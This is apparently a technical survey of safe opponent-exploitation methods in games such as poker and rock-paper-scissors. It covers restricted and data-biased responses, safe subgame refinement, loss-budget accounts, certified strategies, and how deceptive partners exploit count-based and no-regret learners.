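The limit of 100 applies only to the simplified game in which the experimenters computed the strategies. An opponent who distinguishes hands that this game treats as the same might win more. The tournament tested the responses against only eight opponents, so its results don't establish a worst case for the full game.

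Solving even the simplified game takes many passes through billions of positions. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014) reduced this work in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* by sampling parts of the game instead of going through all of it. Their method learned faster than the standard method in small games. In limit Texas Hold'em, it quickly found strategies that exploited opponents more than an equilibrium strategy did.

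### Trusting the model only where there are observations

Using a single p means treating the whole model as equally reliable. In poker, a modeller may have thousands of observations of its opponent's first bets and none of how the opponent plays a rare sequence of raises. Johanson and Bowling found that as they raised p, restricted responses did better against the model of their aggressive program but worse against the program itself, because the responses had adapted to errors in the model.

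Their alternative, the *data-biased response*, sets a separate probability for each decision in an otherwise similar modified game. At each decision, the opponent must follow the model with a probability that depends on how often the modeller has observed the opponent there, and it plays freely the rest of the time. At a decision the modeller has never observed, the probability is zero, so the modeller prepares for the worst case instead of guessing that the opponent will call.

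Johanson and Bowling tried several rules for setting the probability. The simplest relied on the model after a single observation, and the resulting responses still adapted to errors, so the guesses had not been the only problem. Three more cautious rules avoided this. One required ten observations before giving the model any weight, and another raised the weight steadily over the first ten. The third set the weight to n/(s + n), where n is the number of observations and s is a constant.

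The last rule is easy to apply to rock-paper-scissors, which has only one decision. Suppose s is 10 and the opponent's record stays at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. The weight reaches 2/3 after 20 rounds and 8/9 after 80. The modeller therefore plays uniformly for the first 20 rounds, then 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper until round 80, and only paper after that.

The method also handled the kinds of poor data that had spoiled restricted responses. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, the responses gained very little, but they became only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum weight stayed below 1. Even games the program played against itself produced useful responses, although games against the opponent that never folded worked better.

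The rule n/(s + n) also has a Bayesian justification. A modeller that starts from imaginary observations may have no good reason to prefer one set of them to another. Johanson and Bowling proved that the data-biased response has the highest worst-case payoff over all starting beliefs worth at most s imaginary observations at each decision, if beliefs about different decisions are independent. This protects against a bad prior and a small sample. The weight still approaches its maximum as observations accumulate, so the rule does not put a fixed limit on exploitability. If that maximum is 1, an opponent who plays one way for long enough can move the modeller's strategy very close to a best response to that play.

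### Solving only the part of the game that comes up

Both methods solve the whole game again whenever the model changes, which is impractical during play in a large game. Strong poker programs usually compute a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game, in advance. They then work out a more detailed strategy for the *subgame*, the part of the game they have reached. When information is hidden, they can't solve the subgame in isolation, because the right strategy depends on how the opponent might have reached it.

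A coin game from Milec and colleagues' 2021 paper shows the danger. The opponent secretly picks version A or B, the modeller picks heads or tails, and the opponent then guesses the modeller's pick. In version A, the opponent wins 2 for correctly guessing heads, 1 for correctly guessing tails and nothing for a wrong guess. In version B, it wins 2 for a wrong guess and 1 for correctly guessing heads, but loses 1 for correctly guessing tails. The modeller's only safe strategy is to play heads 2/3 of the time, which holds its average loss to 4/3. At equilibrium, the opponent picks B 2/3 of the time. If the modeller treats that frequency as fixed and solves only the rest of the game, any frequency of heads from 1/3 to 3/4 looks equally good. But if it plays heads 1/3 of the time, an opponent who always picks B and guesses heads wins 5/3 on average.

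Safe methods add an artificial choice, called a *gadget*, at the start of the subgame. The gadget lets the opponent either change how it reached the subgame or decline to enter and take the payoff the blueprint would have allowed it. The new strategy therefore has to work against an opponent who adjusts its earlier play.

*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced *safe exploitation search*, which adds an opponent model to this procedure. At the start of a subgame, the opponent could be in any of several situations, such as holding different cards. The modeller looks for a strategy that reduces what the opponent can win in these situations, compared with the blueprint. The modeller gives weight α to the average reduction, using the model's estimate of how likely each situation is, and weight 1 − α to the smallest reduction. To find the strategy,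 the modeller solves a game in which a hidden coin flip again decides whether chance picks the situation, according to the model, or the opponent does.

Safe exploitation search uses the model only to predict which situation the opponent is in. It assumes that the opponent plays perfectly from then on, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the model. Liu and colleagues compared it with a variant that also took the opponent's later moves from the model. In one poker test with a slightly wrong model, giving the model full weight produced an exploitability of 55 with safe exploitation search and 981 with the variant. With a weight of 0.3, safe exploitation search won slightly more and was slightly less exploitable than with no weight on the model.

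Its guarantee depends on the opponent, however. Let τ be the largest relative difference between the model's probability for a situation and the probability of that situation at equilibrium. Liu and colleagues proved that the new strategy's exploitability exceeds that of the best possible refinement of the blueprint by at most 2Δ/(1 − (2τ + 1)α), where Δ measures the blueprint's error. The bound holds only when (2τ + 1)α is below 1. If the model gives one hand twice its equilibrium probability, τ is at least 1, so α must stay below 1/3. With τ = 1 and α = 0.3, the bound is ten times as large as with no exploitation. If the model gives any probability to a situation that never arises at equilibrium, there is no bound for any α above 0. The guarantee is therefore weakest against opponents far from equilibrium, who usually offer the most to exploit.

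### Looking a few moves ahead

Milec and colleagues' 2021 method keeps the two copies of the restricted Nash game but looks only a few moves ahead in each. Beyond that depth, it uses an estimate of what each position is worth if both sides play optimally. Unlike safe exploitation search, it uses the opponent model to choose the opponent's moves within the searched part of one copy. The bound is still Gp/(1 − p), plus terms for errors in the estimated values and in the solution of each subgame.

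To keep this bound, the modeller has to measure how exploitable it is becoming, but the usual gadgets measure this incorrectly. In one small example, the true worst-case payoff in the free copy is −3. One common gadget gives −3.5, which makes the modeller too cautious, and another gives −2, which lets it take more risk than intended. Milec and colleagues therefore keep all the earlier subgames in the calculation, so the problem grows at every step. They consider this workable for short games such as poker but not for long ones such as Stratego. Versions with the usual gadgets are faster but lose the guarantee.

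In Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, p = 0.5 allows an exploitability as large as the gain, but the measured exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. The method could earn more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy with almost no exploitability. But when the value estimates were imprecise and the opponent played close to optimally, exploitability could exceed the gain. Safe exploitation search was almost unexploitable in the same tests but gained only slightly more than the best equilibrium strategy.

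With p at 1, the method becomes a depth-limited best response, and its exploitability has no bound. Milec and colleagues tried this version in no-limit Texas Hold'em against SlumBot, a public poker program whose strategy its author had given them. The method won 1.77 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), more than twice what it would have won if SlumBot had folded every hand. This result shows how much a player can win with a nearly perfect model, but it is not evidence that the method is safe.

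A method that assumes optimal play beyond its search depth misses any mistakes the opponent makes there. Milec and colleagues' 2025 paper illustrates this with Battleships on a two-by-two board, where each player hides one single-square ship. The opponent always shoots at the top-left corner last, so a ship placed there is certain to win. When the 2021 method looked one or two opponent moves ahead, it scored 0.25, no better than equilibrium play. It scored 1 only when it looked three opponent moves ahead.

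The 2025 method scored 1 at every search depth. Where the search stops, each player picks one complete strategy for the rest of the game from a short list. In the copy of the game where the opponent follows the model, the model's continuation replaces the opponent's list. Against an opponent in Leduc Hold'em who folded too often in the second round, this replacement raised the gain from 1 to 4.2 chips. Against 1,000 random opponents, the gain was 2.54 with the replacement and 2.48 without it.

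The resulting strategy is an exact restricted Nash response if each list contains every unmixed strategy that no other strategy dominates. For a five-by-five Battleships game with two small ships, that would be about 10<sup>25</sup> strategies. The lists in the experiments contained two to four strategies, and a list that short may omit the reply that would hurt the modeller most. In Leduc Hold'em, with only two strategies on the modeller's list, the method couldn't produce an unexploitable strategy at any value of p.

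### No more exploitable than before

In a game too large to solve exactly, the modeller's starting strategy, called the blueprint, is already exploitable, so it doesn't meet a worst-case loss limit of zero even before any adaptation. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, propose a different standard called *adaptation safety*, which a method meets if the strategy it produces is never more exploitable than the blueprint.

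In their example, the blueprint for rock-paper-scissors is 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors, which has an exploitability of 1/4. It loses 1/4 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. Switching to 1/2 rock, 1/4 paper and 1/4 scissors wins 1/4 a round against that opponent, and the exploitability is still 1/4. The modeller could win 1/2 a round with the same exploitability by playing 7/12 rock, 1/12 paper and 1/3 scissors, which is the epsilon-safe best response with ε set to the blueprint's exploitability.

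Adaptation safety is stricter when the blueprint is less exploitable. With an equilibrium strategy as the blueprint, it requires a worst-case loss of zero. But in rock-paper-scissors, a blueprint of always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, so every strategy qualifies.

Ge and colleagues' search method, like safe exploitation search, uses the model to estimate which situation the opponent is in. But it makes safety a condition instead of trading it off against gain, so there is no α to tune. The opponent must not be able to win more in any situation than it could against the blueprint. Among the strategies that meet this condition, the method picks the one that most reduces the opponent's expected winnings according to the model. Because the condition covers every situation separately, a wrong model can't make the modeller more exploitable than the blueprint.

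In practice, the program enforces the condition through a penalty of limited size β, and the guarantee can fail if β is too small. Ge and colleagues proved that the exploitability then exceeds the blueprint's by at most the range of possible payoffs divided by β. If payoffs run from −1 to 1, a β of 200 limits the excess to 0.01. If β was too small, the opponent in the solved game always chooses to enter the subgame in at least one situation. The program can check for this, raise β and solve again.

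In Leduc Hold'em and a larger poker game, the resulting strategies were less exploitable than the blueprint, and errors in the model hardly changed this. Safe exploitation search reduced exploitability in the larger game but was less effective in Leduc. A restricted Nash response adapted to subgames became more exploitable as the model's error grew, but when the errors were small, it won more in Leduc than Ge and colleagues' method. Their method does not use predictions about what the opponent will do next, so it would also miss the Battleships player's habit of leaving one corner until last.

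## How much an agent can risk over repeated play

A limit on exploitability applies to one round at a time, and small losses add up. A modeller that plays rock-paper-scissors with an exploitability of 0.1 can expect to lose 100 points over 1,000 rounds to an opponent who always finds the most damaging reply. McCracken and Bowling considered a fixed limit unsatisfactory because it leaves the modeller exploitable even when its model keeps failing, and prevents it from playing a full best response even when its model keeps succeeding. They instead let the limit rise after gains and fall after losses.

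### An allowance that follows results

In their method, *Safe Policy Selection*, the modeller has an allowance ε<sub>t</sub> in round t and plays the epsilon-safe best response for that allowance. It then updates the allowance:

ε<sub>t+1</sub> = ε<sub>t</sub> + f(t+1) + V<sub>t</sub> − v

Here v is the safety value, and V<sub>t</sub> is the expected payoff of the modeller's mixed strategy against the action the opponent took. f(t) is a top-up fixed in advance, and the first allowance is f(1). Top-ups must be positive, and their average must approach zero as the number of rounds grows. McCracken and Bowling set f(t) to β/t, where β is the gap between the safety value and the lowest possible payoff. In rock-paper-scissors β is 1, so the top-ups are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

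With an allowance of 1, the modeller can play any strategy in the first round. Suppose it plays paper. If the opponent plays scissors, the modeller loses 1 and its next allowance is 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 1/2. If the opponent plays rock, the modeller wins 1 and its next allowance is 2.5, enough for at least two more rounds of any strategy. Against an opponent who inflicts the largest possible loss every time, the allowance in round t is the latest top-up, 1/t.

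The total expected loss cannot exceed the sum of the top-ups. To prove this, let g<sub>t</sub> = V<sub>t</sub> − v be the gain in round t.

1. Adding up the updates gives ε<sub>T</sub> = f(1) + … + f(T) + g<sub>1</sub> + … + g<sub>T−1</sub>.
2. The strategy in round T is epsilon-safe for the allowance ε<sub>T</sub>, so g<sub>T</sub> ≥ −ε<sub>T</sub>.
3. Combining the two gives g<sub>1</sub> + … + g<sub>T</sub> ≥ −(f(1) + … + f(T)).

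This holds for any sequence of actions, even if the opponent knows the method and the modeller's current strategy. With top-ups of 1/t, the bound is about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds and about 14.4 over a million, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Top-ups of 1/t² would keep the total below 1.65, but would leave the modeller less to experiment with. In informal trials, McCracken and Bowling found that top-ups shrinking more slowly than 1/t made the modeller more exploitable in the short run.

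A small allowance can grow quickly once the model starts predicting correctly. After 99 rounds of the worst possible results, the allowance is 0.01. If the modeller now favours paper as much as the allowance permits, it gains twice the allowance when the opponent plays rock and loses the allowance otherwise. Three rocks in a row raise the allowance to 0.04, then 0.13, then 0.40. If the opponent plays paper or scissors during this run, the allowance falls back to about 0.01.

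### Safe Policy Selection in a tournament

McCracken and Bowling tested the method on the 24 modelling programs from the rock-paper-scissors competition. They modified one program at a time and left its opponents unchanged. Whenever the original program recommended an action, the modified version played the strategy within the allowance that gave this action the highest probability. The scores below are totals over 24 matches of 1,000 rounds, averaged over 50 tournaments.

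| Program | Original score | Score with Safe Policy Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder | 4,123 | 4,116 |
| RussRocker4 | 1,583 | 2,731 |
| Marble | 808 | 2,090 |
| Inocencio | −3,546 | 1,177 |
| Peterbot | −19,674 | 101 |

Fifteen of the 24 programs gained significantly. Four scored lower, but none of the declines was statistically significant. All 24 finished above zero, including the five that had originally finished below it.

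The gains came mainly from matches that the programs had been losing. RussRocker4 lost to Iocaine Powder by 519 points on average without the method and by 14 with it, while its 992-point win over Peterbot stayed the same. A loss of 14 is larger than the bound of 7.5, but the bound applies to expected payoffs, and an average of 50 matches can be several points off by chance. Across the matches that the original programs lost, the modified versions lost by an average of 3.7 points. In matches that the originals won, the modified versions scored about 4.5 points less on average.

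Safe Policy Selection does not guarantee that a successful modeller keeps its winnings. A program called Knucklehead beat Peterbot by 803 points without the method but by only 279 with it. McCracken and Bowling suggest that even a slight change in one program's behaviour can trigger a different style of play in another.

They also compared Safe Policy Selection with Hedge, a learning rule that shifts probability towards options that have done well so far. Here Hedge chose between following the program's recommendation and playing uniformly. Hedge has the broader guarantee, since its expected total over 1,000 rounds falls at most about 37 points below that of the better option. In the tournament, however, it significantly raised the scores of only 12 programs and significantly lowered those of five of the stronger ones. Hedge can only mix its two options, whereas Safe Policy Selection can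 use any strategy within its allowance.

The proof assumes that each round is a fresh copy of the same game. McCracken and Bowling note that it fails when an action also changes the situation in later rounds.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Jeary and Turrini object that Safe Policy Selection reaches the safety value only as the number of rounds approaches infinity. In a finite match, the modeller can fall below it, by 7.5 points in the example. A stricter rule would require the expected total over any number of rounds to be at least what an equilibrium strategy guarantees.

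Setting every top-up to zero would satisfy this rule, but the first allowance would then also be zero, so the modeller would have to start with an equilibrium strategy. It also seems unable to gain the allowance it needs to play anything else. According to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that exploiting an opponent without risking the safety value was impossible. Ganzfried and Sandholm then refuted their own conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, published as a conference paper in 2012 and a journal article in 2015.

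How much the modeller can safely risk depends on *gifts*. An opponent's strategy is a gift if the modeller has some equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the modeller expects to earn more than the safety value, and it can risk the excess later.

Plain rock-paper-scissors offers no gifts because its only equilibrium strategy is uniform play, which earns the same on average against every reply. An opponent who plays rock half the time forever is making a mistake, but the modeller can't profit from it without departing from uniform play. Under the strict rule, the modeller must keep playing uniformly and earning 0 a round. With Safe Policy Selection, it can risk 7.5 points for a chance to win nearly 250 over 1,000 rounds.

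Suppose the opponent has a fourth action, forfeiting, which loses 1 whatever the modeller plays. Uniform play is still the modeller's only equilibrium strategy, but it now earns 1 whenever the opponent forfeits. One forfeit adds 1 to the modeller's account, and the modeller can then risk one round of playing paper, which has an exploitability of 1. If the opponent plays scissors in that round, the account returns to 0 and the modeller goes back to uniform play. If the opponent plays rock, the account rises to 2. If the opponent also plays paper, the account stays at 1 and the modeller can play paper again.

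### Why lucky winnings don't count

The modeller must not add its actual winnings to the account. Suppose it does so in plain rock-paper-scissors, starting with an empty account, and plays paper whenever the account holds at least 1 and uniformly at random otherwise. With probability 1/3, it wins the first round by luck. An opponent who knows the rule then plays scissors and wins 1. The modeller's expected payoff is 0 in the first round and -1/3 in the second, so it expects to lose 1/3 over the two rounds.

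Bad luck doesn't cancel this out. A modeller that loses the first round has −1 in its account and returns to uniform play, which earns 0 on average and so doesn't recover the loss. Over 1,000 rounds, the opponent can expect to gain about 20 points from the extra risks the modeller takes after lucky wins.

Under the correct rule, *risk what you've won in expectation*, the modeller keeps an account of how much it can risk. Each round, it adds the expected payoff of its mixed strategy against the opponent's action, minus the safety value. Uniform play has an expected payoff of 0 against every action, so a lucky win adds nothing. In a game with simultaneous moves, this is the Safe Policy Selection update without the top-ups, and the same proof applies. The account never falls below zero, so the modeller's total expected payoff never falls below the guarantee.

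Poker requires more care, because a single hand shows only a small part of the opponent's strategy. Under the rule Jeary and Turrini describe, the modeller assumes that the opponent would have played as damagingly as possible wherever the hand didn't show otherwise. It then credits itself with its expected payoff against that imagined opponent, minus the safety value.

Kuhn poker shows how cautious this is. Each player antes one chip and gets one card from a deck of king, queen and jack. The first player can bet a chip or check. In one equilibrium strategy, the first player always bets with a king, never bets with a queen, and bluffs with a jack a third of the time. Suppose the modeller plays this strategy, bluffs with a jack, and sees the opponent fold a king. By folding, the opponent lost one chip instead of winning two, a difference of three chips.

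The account rises by only 1/6 of a chip. The opponent holds a king against a jack and faces a bet in one hand out of 18, so a habit of folding kings to bets costs it an average of 3/18 of a chip per hand. The modeller also sees the mistake in only one hand out of 18, so on average it credits an eighteenth of what the opponent gives away.

The same caution applies when the modeller takes a risk. If its strategy has an exploitability of 0.1, the account falls by the full 0.1 after any hand in which the opponent's observed play fits the most damaging reply, even if the opponent's strategy was poor elsewhere. The rule also assumes the modeller sees the opponent's card after every hand. If the folded card had stayed hidden, the modeller could not safely have credited the account, because the opponent might have folded a queen, which costs nothing on average against this strategy.

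### When to spend the account

Jeary and Turrini discuss three ways of using the account. *Risk what you've won in expectation* uses the whole balance as the limit for the next epsilon-safe best response. The second method plays an equilibrium strategy until the balance is at least as large as the exploitability of a full best response, then plays that response. The third waits until the balance is large enough to allow a full best response in all the remaining rounds.

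Ganzfried and Sandholm's versions need at least one exact equilibrium strategy, which is rarely available in large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore replaced the safety value in the calculation with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the modeller starts from. Under the resulting guarantee, which they call *prime-safe*, the modeller's expected average payoff stays at or above that worst case, although the payoff in individual rounds may fall below it.

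The experiments used a six-card version of Kuhn poker. The modeller always moved first, which is a disadvantage, so even equilibrium play has a negative value. Some starting strategies were crudely adapted from games with fewer cards. One opponent chose every action at random. Another played randomly for the first 100 hands, then played a full best response for the remaining 900. The table gives average payoffs, in antes per hand, for the method that risks its whole balance, over 40,000 matches of 1,000 hands.

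| Cards in the game used to compute the starting strategy | Worst case of that strategy | Random opponent: no exploitation | Random opponent: risking gains | Switching opponent: no exploitation | Switching opponent: risking gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.061 | 0.141 | 0.270 | −0.041 | −0.035 |
| 5 | −0.072 | 0.050 | 0.371 | −0.060 | −0.035 |
| 4 | −0.075 | 0.079 | 0.400 | −0.060 | −0.034 |
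| 3 | −0.098 | 0.036 | 0.481 | −0.085 | −0.047 |

The weakest starting strategy won the most from the random opponent once it could risk its gains, because its lower guarantee gave it more to risk. The amount it can risk grows whenever an opponent doesn't exploit the starting strategy as hard as possible, and even an equilibrium player doesn't. Part of that amount therefore comes from safety the modeller had already given up by accepting a lower guarantee, not from gifts in the original sense.

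All three methods met their guarantee against the switching opponent. The method that saves what it can risk for the end did slightly worse against this opponent than no exploitation would have, because the opponent played randomly at first and was already playing well when the method used its best response.

Ge and colleagues also measure safety against the starting strategy, but they require every new strategy to be no more exploitable than that one. Jeary and Turrini's rule allows a more exploitable strategy as long as earlier gains cover the difference.

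### Checking a strategy before playing it

Both kinds of account track what the opponent has done, and in poker, keeping the gift account requires seeing cards that usually stay hidden. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Boning Li and Longbo Huang, July 2026) proposes a method that uses no account. The modeller may play any strategy whose exploitability is within a fixed budget, and it computes the exploitability of the exact strategy it is about to play. The method has three steps, which the modeller repeats at set points in the match.

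The modeller first looks for reliable evidence that the opponent departs from equilibrium. It sorts similar decisions into groups (12 in Leduc Hold'em) and counts how often the opponent takes each action in each group. It then puts a *confidence sequence* around each frequency, which is a range that is valid at every point in the match. The ranges are wide enough that, under Li and Huang's assumptions, the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5%, however often the modeller checks. The modeller confirms a deviation only when the whole range lies more than 0.10 from the equilibrium frequency.

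Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 30% of the time in some group, and the range for this opponent is 45% to 65%. The modeller then assumes the opponent raises 45% of the time, because those 15 extra percentage points are the smallest deviation from equilibrium that fits the range. Where it has confirmed nothing, it assumes equilibrium play.

Next, the modeller computes a restricted response to this model, in which the opponent follows the model with probability p at each decision and plays freely otherwise. It tries values of p from 0 to 0.9, moving up by at most two steps at a time.

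Finally, the modeller computes the best response to each candidate in the full game. The candidate's *certificate* is the amount by which this response beats the value of the game. If the certificate exceeds the budget, the modeller discards the candidate and tries a lower p. Otherwise, the modeller plays the candidate unchanged.

No opponent can win more against a strategy than the best response to it does, so the modeller's expected loss in any hand is at most the certificate. This bound doesn't depend on the opponent model, though a wrong model can reduce the gain. A small error in the computed value of the game widens the bound by the same amount.

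Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc Hold'em with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Half of the 24 opponents played equilibrium strategies with one or two isolated blunders, and the other half deviated slightly at every decision. Each match lasted 800 hands, and the gains below are averages over the last fifth, in chips per hand above the value of the game.

| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
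|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | 11 | No limit |
| Half best response, half equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Certified restricted response | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |

The gate played equilibrium, tested a suspected weakness in a tenth of hands, and switched to a full best response only after its winnings from those tests confirmed a profit. The certified method gained 6.2 times as much as the gate. Three opponents beat the gate because it kept losing on tests that never showed whether exploiting the weakness was profitable.

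Using the same opponent model, the mixture of best response and equilibrium gained slightly more than the certified method, but its exploitability reached 2.04, nearly 14 times the budget. The mixture is so exploitable because the best response can be extreme even when the model is close to equilibrium, and playing it half the time only halves its exploitability.

A restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 also stayed within the budget and gained nearly as much. However, it stayed within the budget by luck, because the method doesn't enforce a limit. In a smaller test, p = 0.7 gave an exploitability of 0.248.

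Every method that could be played without knowing the opponent fell far short of the 1.169 available. One reason is the budget, and another is that small deviations take many observations to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that distinguishing an action frequency of 28% from an equilibrium frequency of 10% takes around 1,000 observations, while 800 hands give only tens of observations for each group. Of the 12 opponents who deviated slightly everywhere, the method acted on one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

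Large mistakes can also go undetected if they occur in rare situations. In a bigger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders that a perfectly informed player could have exploited for 1.3 or 1.4 chips a hand. The certified method won nothing from them in 800 hands because the situations where they blundered were too rare.

The check is fast where it is possible. In Leduc it took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds to compute the candidate. But it requires a best response over the whole game, and Li and Huang only used games small enough to compute one exactly. Checking a simplified version of a larger game would not cover the full game.

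### What a deceiver can still take

The three guarantees allow different total losses. Safe Policy Selection allows a total loss that grows more and more slowly, reaching 7.5 points after 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The gift account allows no expected loss. A certificate limit of 0.15 chips a hand adds up to 120 chips over 800 hands and 1,200 over 8,000.

Under Safe Policy Selection, a deceiver can win back everything it lost while misleading the model, plus the top-ups to the modeller's allowance. Suppose the deceiver plays rock until the modeller is 40 points ahead, then switches to scissors. The modeller's allowance is now above 40, so if its model adapts slowly, the modeller can lose its whole lead and a few points more. The deceiver can finish ahead by at most the sum of the top-ups, and it gains that full amount if the modeller's loss in the last round uses up its whole remaining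 allowance.

If an agent risks only the gifts it has received, a deceiver can recover everything it gave away but cannot expect to end up ahead. This guarantee is weaker when the agent starts from an approximate equilibrium, because the deceiver can also take what the starting strategy already conceded. In the six-card game, the weakest starting strategy was 0.037 antes a hand worse than equilibrium play in the worst case, so a deceiver could expect to win up to 37 antes more over 1,000 hands than the value of the game gives it.

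A per-hand limit doesn't depend on earlier results, so the deceiver can win chips without losing any first, and the limit doesn't shrink after the modeller loses. Li and Huang tested an opponent that displayed a strong bias and then switched to the best response. In the hardest of five runs, the certified method lost 0.009 chips a hand, or about 7 chips over the match, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25 a hand, or about 1,000 chips. The largest certificate in these tests was only 0.069, because the modeller had confirmed too little to take larger risks. Li and Huang did not design the deceiver to find the method's worst case, so 0.009 is not a bound, and the guaranteed limit against such an opponent is still 120 chips.

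Guo also limits the risk of each hand separately. His poker simulations allow a risk of half a chip per hand, which could total 500,000 chips over a million hands in the worst case.

A limit per hand has one advantage over an account, since it prevents large losses in a short time. A modeller with 60 chips of credit could play the most exploitable strategies in Leduc for nearly ten hands in a row. Li and Huang's modeller can never risk more than 0.15 in one hand, however well it has done so far.

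The modeller could have both kinds of protection by subtracting each hand's certificate from a fixed total and returning to equilibrium play when the total runs out. Its expected loss over the match could then never exceed that total. With a total of 7.5 chips, it could play 50 hands at the limit of 0.15 chips per hand, or 750 hands at 0.01. The second plan gives it more hands in which to confirm a weakness but less room to profit from that weakness on each hand.

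*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (2011) guarantees, with high probability, that the modeller's expected payoff is above the safety value. The modeller works with a set of possible strategies that is highly likely to contain the opponent's actual strategy. This lets it exploit a biased rock-paper-scissors player who never gives it a gift. But the guarantee is weakest against a deceiver, because a set built from past play is a poor guide to an opponent who has planned to change strategy. The certificate and the two accounts hold even then, because their bounds don't depend on the opponent model.

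## Partners who train a learner and then change course

A loss budget limits how much a learner can lose to a deceptive partner, but many learning rules have no such budget. They use the partner's past actions as a forecast and favour whatever would have done well against those actions. A partner who knows this can choose each action partly to influence the forecast and benefit later.

### A learner that only counts

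Ahmadi and colleagues study *count-based learners*, which choose their next mixed strategy based only on how many times the partner has played each action, either since the start or over a fixed number of recent rounds. The main example, *follow the leader*, works like fictitious play and picks the action that would have earned the most against all the partner's past actions.

The *deception bonus* measures what a partner gains by deceiving such a learner. It is what the partner earns from its best sequence of actions, minus what the Stackelberg payoff would have given it over the same rounds. The *Stackelberg payoff* is the most a player can earn per round by openly committing to a fixed mixed strategy and letting the other player best respond. Randomising doesn't count as deception here, so a poker player who bluffs at a fixed, announced rate deceives nobody.

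One of their games amounts to guessing a coin. The partner shows heads or tails, and the learner guesses or passes. Each cell gives the partner's payoff and then the learner's. The reward for passing is so small that it totals less than 1 over the whole match.

| Partner | Learner guesses heads | Learner guesses tails | Learner passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, tiny |
| Tails | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, tiny |

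If the partner announces that it will clearly favour one side, the learner guesses that side and the partner loses on average. If it announces even odds, the learner passes. The partner therefore earns at most 0 on average from any strategy it announces.

Suppose the partner alternates instead, starting with tails. The learner follows the leader and settles ties in favour of the option listed first.

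| Round | Record so far | Learner | Partner | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Guesses heads | Tails | 1 |
| 2 | 0 heads, 1 tails | Guesses tails | Heads | 1 |
| 3 | 1 heads, 1 tails | Passes | Tails | 0 |
| 4 | 1 heads, 2 tails | Guesses tails | Heads | 1 |
| 5 | 2 heads, 2 tails | Passes | Tails | 0 |
| 6 | 2 heads, 3 tails | Guesses tails | Heads | 1 |

The last two rows then repeat. Over 1,000 rounds the partner earns 501 points, all from the deception bonus. The learner loses almost as much, although it could have passed every time and lost nothing. No other sequence earns the partner more, because every win brings the record closer to a tie, and from a tie the partner must play a round that earns nothing to unbalance the record again.

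The learner's record is accurate throughout, since the partner does play heads half the time. But the learner treats the next action as a random draw from that record, even though the order of play makes that action completely predictable.

A partner can earn a bonus only if some history of play would change what the learner does. In another of their games, the partner would get 10 if the learner chose a particular action, but no history can make the learner choose it, because it always gives the learner 0 and the alternative always gives 1. The partner can only best respond to the alternative, which earns it 1 a round, the same as it would earn by announcing its plan.

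Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in random games against a follow-the-leader learner. They drew every payoff independently between −1 and 1 and ran 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in mixed-interest games, where it stayed low. Over 25 rounds, it rose with the number of actions in zero-sum games and stayed roughly flat in mixed-interest ones. When each player had three actions, the bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. They conclude that deception tends to help the deceiver in competitive settings but gains little where the players could cooperate.

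Part of the zero-sum result probably comes from predictability alone. Follow the leader doesn't randomise, so a partner who knows the counts also knows the learner's next action. In rock-paper-scissors, the partner can play the winning reply and earn 1 in every round. This counts as a deception bonus, even though the partner doesn't need to create a false impression.

### What no-regret learning protects in zero-sum games

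*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every deterministic rule has this weakness, because an adversary who can predict the learner's action can make it the wrong one each time. A learner needs to randomise to avoid this. Its *regret* is what the best single action would have earned against the partner's actual sequence of actions, minus what the learner earned. A *no-regret* learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero (or below) as the match gets longer, whatever the partner does.

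Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, is a no-regret rule. It plays each action with probability proportional to e<sup>ηS</sup>, where S is the total the action would have earned so far and η (eta) is the learning rate. With a well-chosen rate, its expected regret in rock-paper-scissors is at most about 47 points over 1,000 rounds.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a learner's low regret limits what a partner can extract from the learner in a zero-sum game.

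1. Take the frequencies with which the partner played its actions over the match. The learner's safe strategy would have earned at least the safety value v per round against them. A mixture can't earn more than its best component, so some single action would also have earned at least v.
2. The learner's total over T rounds is therefore at least vT minus its regret.
3. In a zero-sum game the partner gains exactly what the learner loses, so it gets at most −vT plus the learner's regret.

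In rock-paper-scissors, the game's value v is 0, so a partner can expect to win at most about 47 points from Hedge over 1,000 rounds, and at most 7.5 from Safe Policy Selection.

A partner can still exploit Hedge within this limit. Guo and Mu worked out the partner's optimal play against Hedge in zero-sum games with two actions each. In their example, the Hedge player picks Up or Down and the partner picks Left or Right. Against Up, the partner wins 1 with Left and 0 with Right. Against Down, the partner loses 1 with Left and wins 3 with Right. Equilibrium play earns the partner 0.6 a round. In a match of 700 rounds, best responding to Hedge's current mixed strategy earns about 0.642 a round once play settles into a cycle, and the optimal sequence earns about 0.667.

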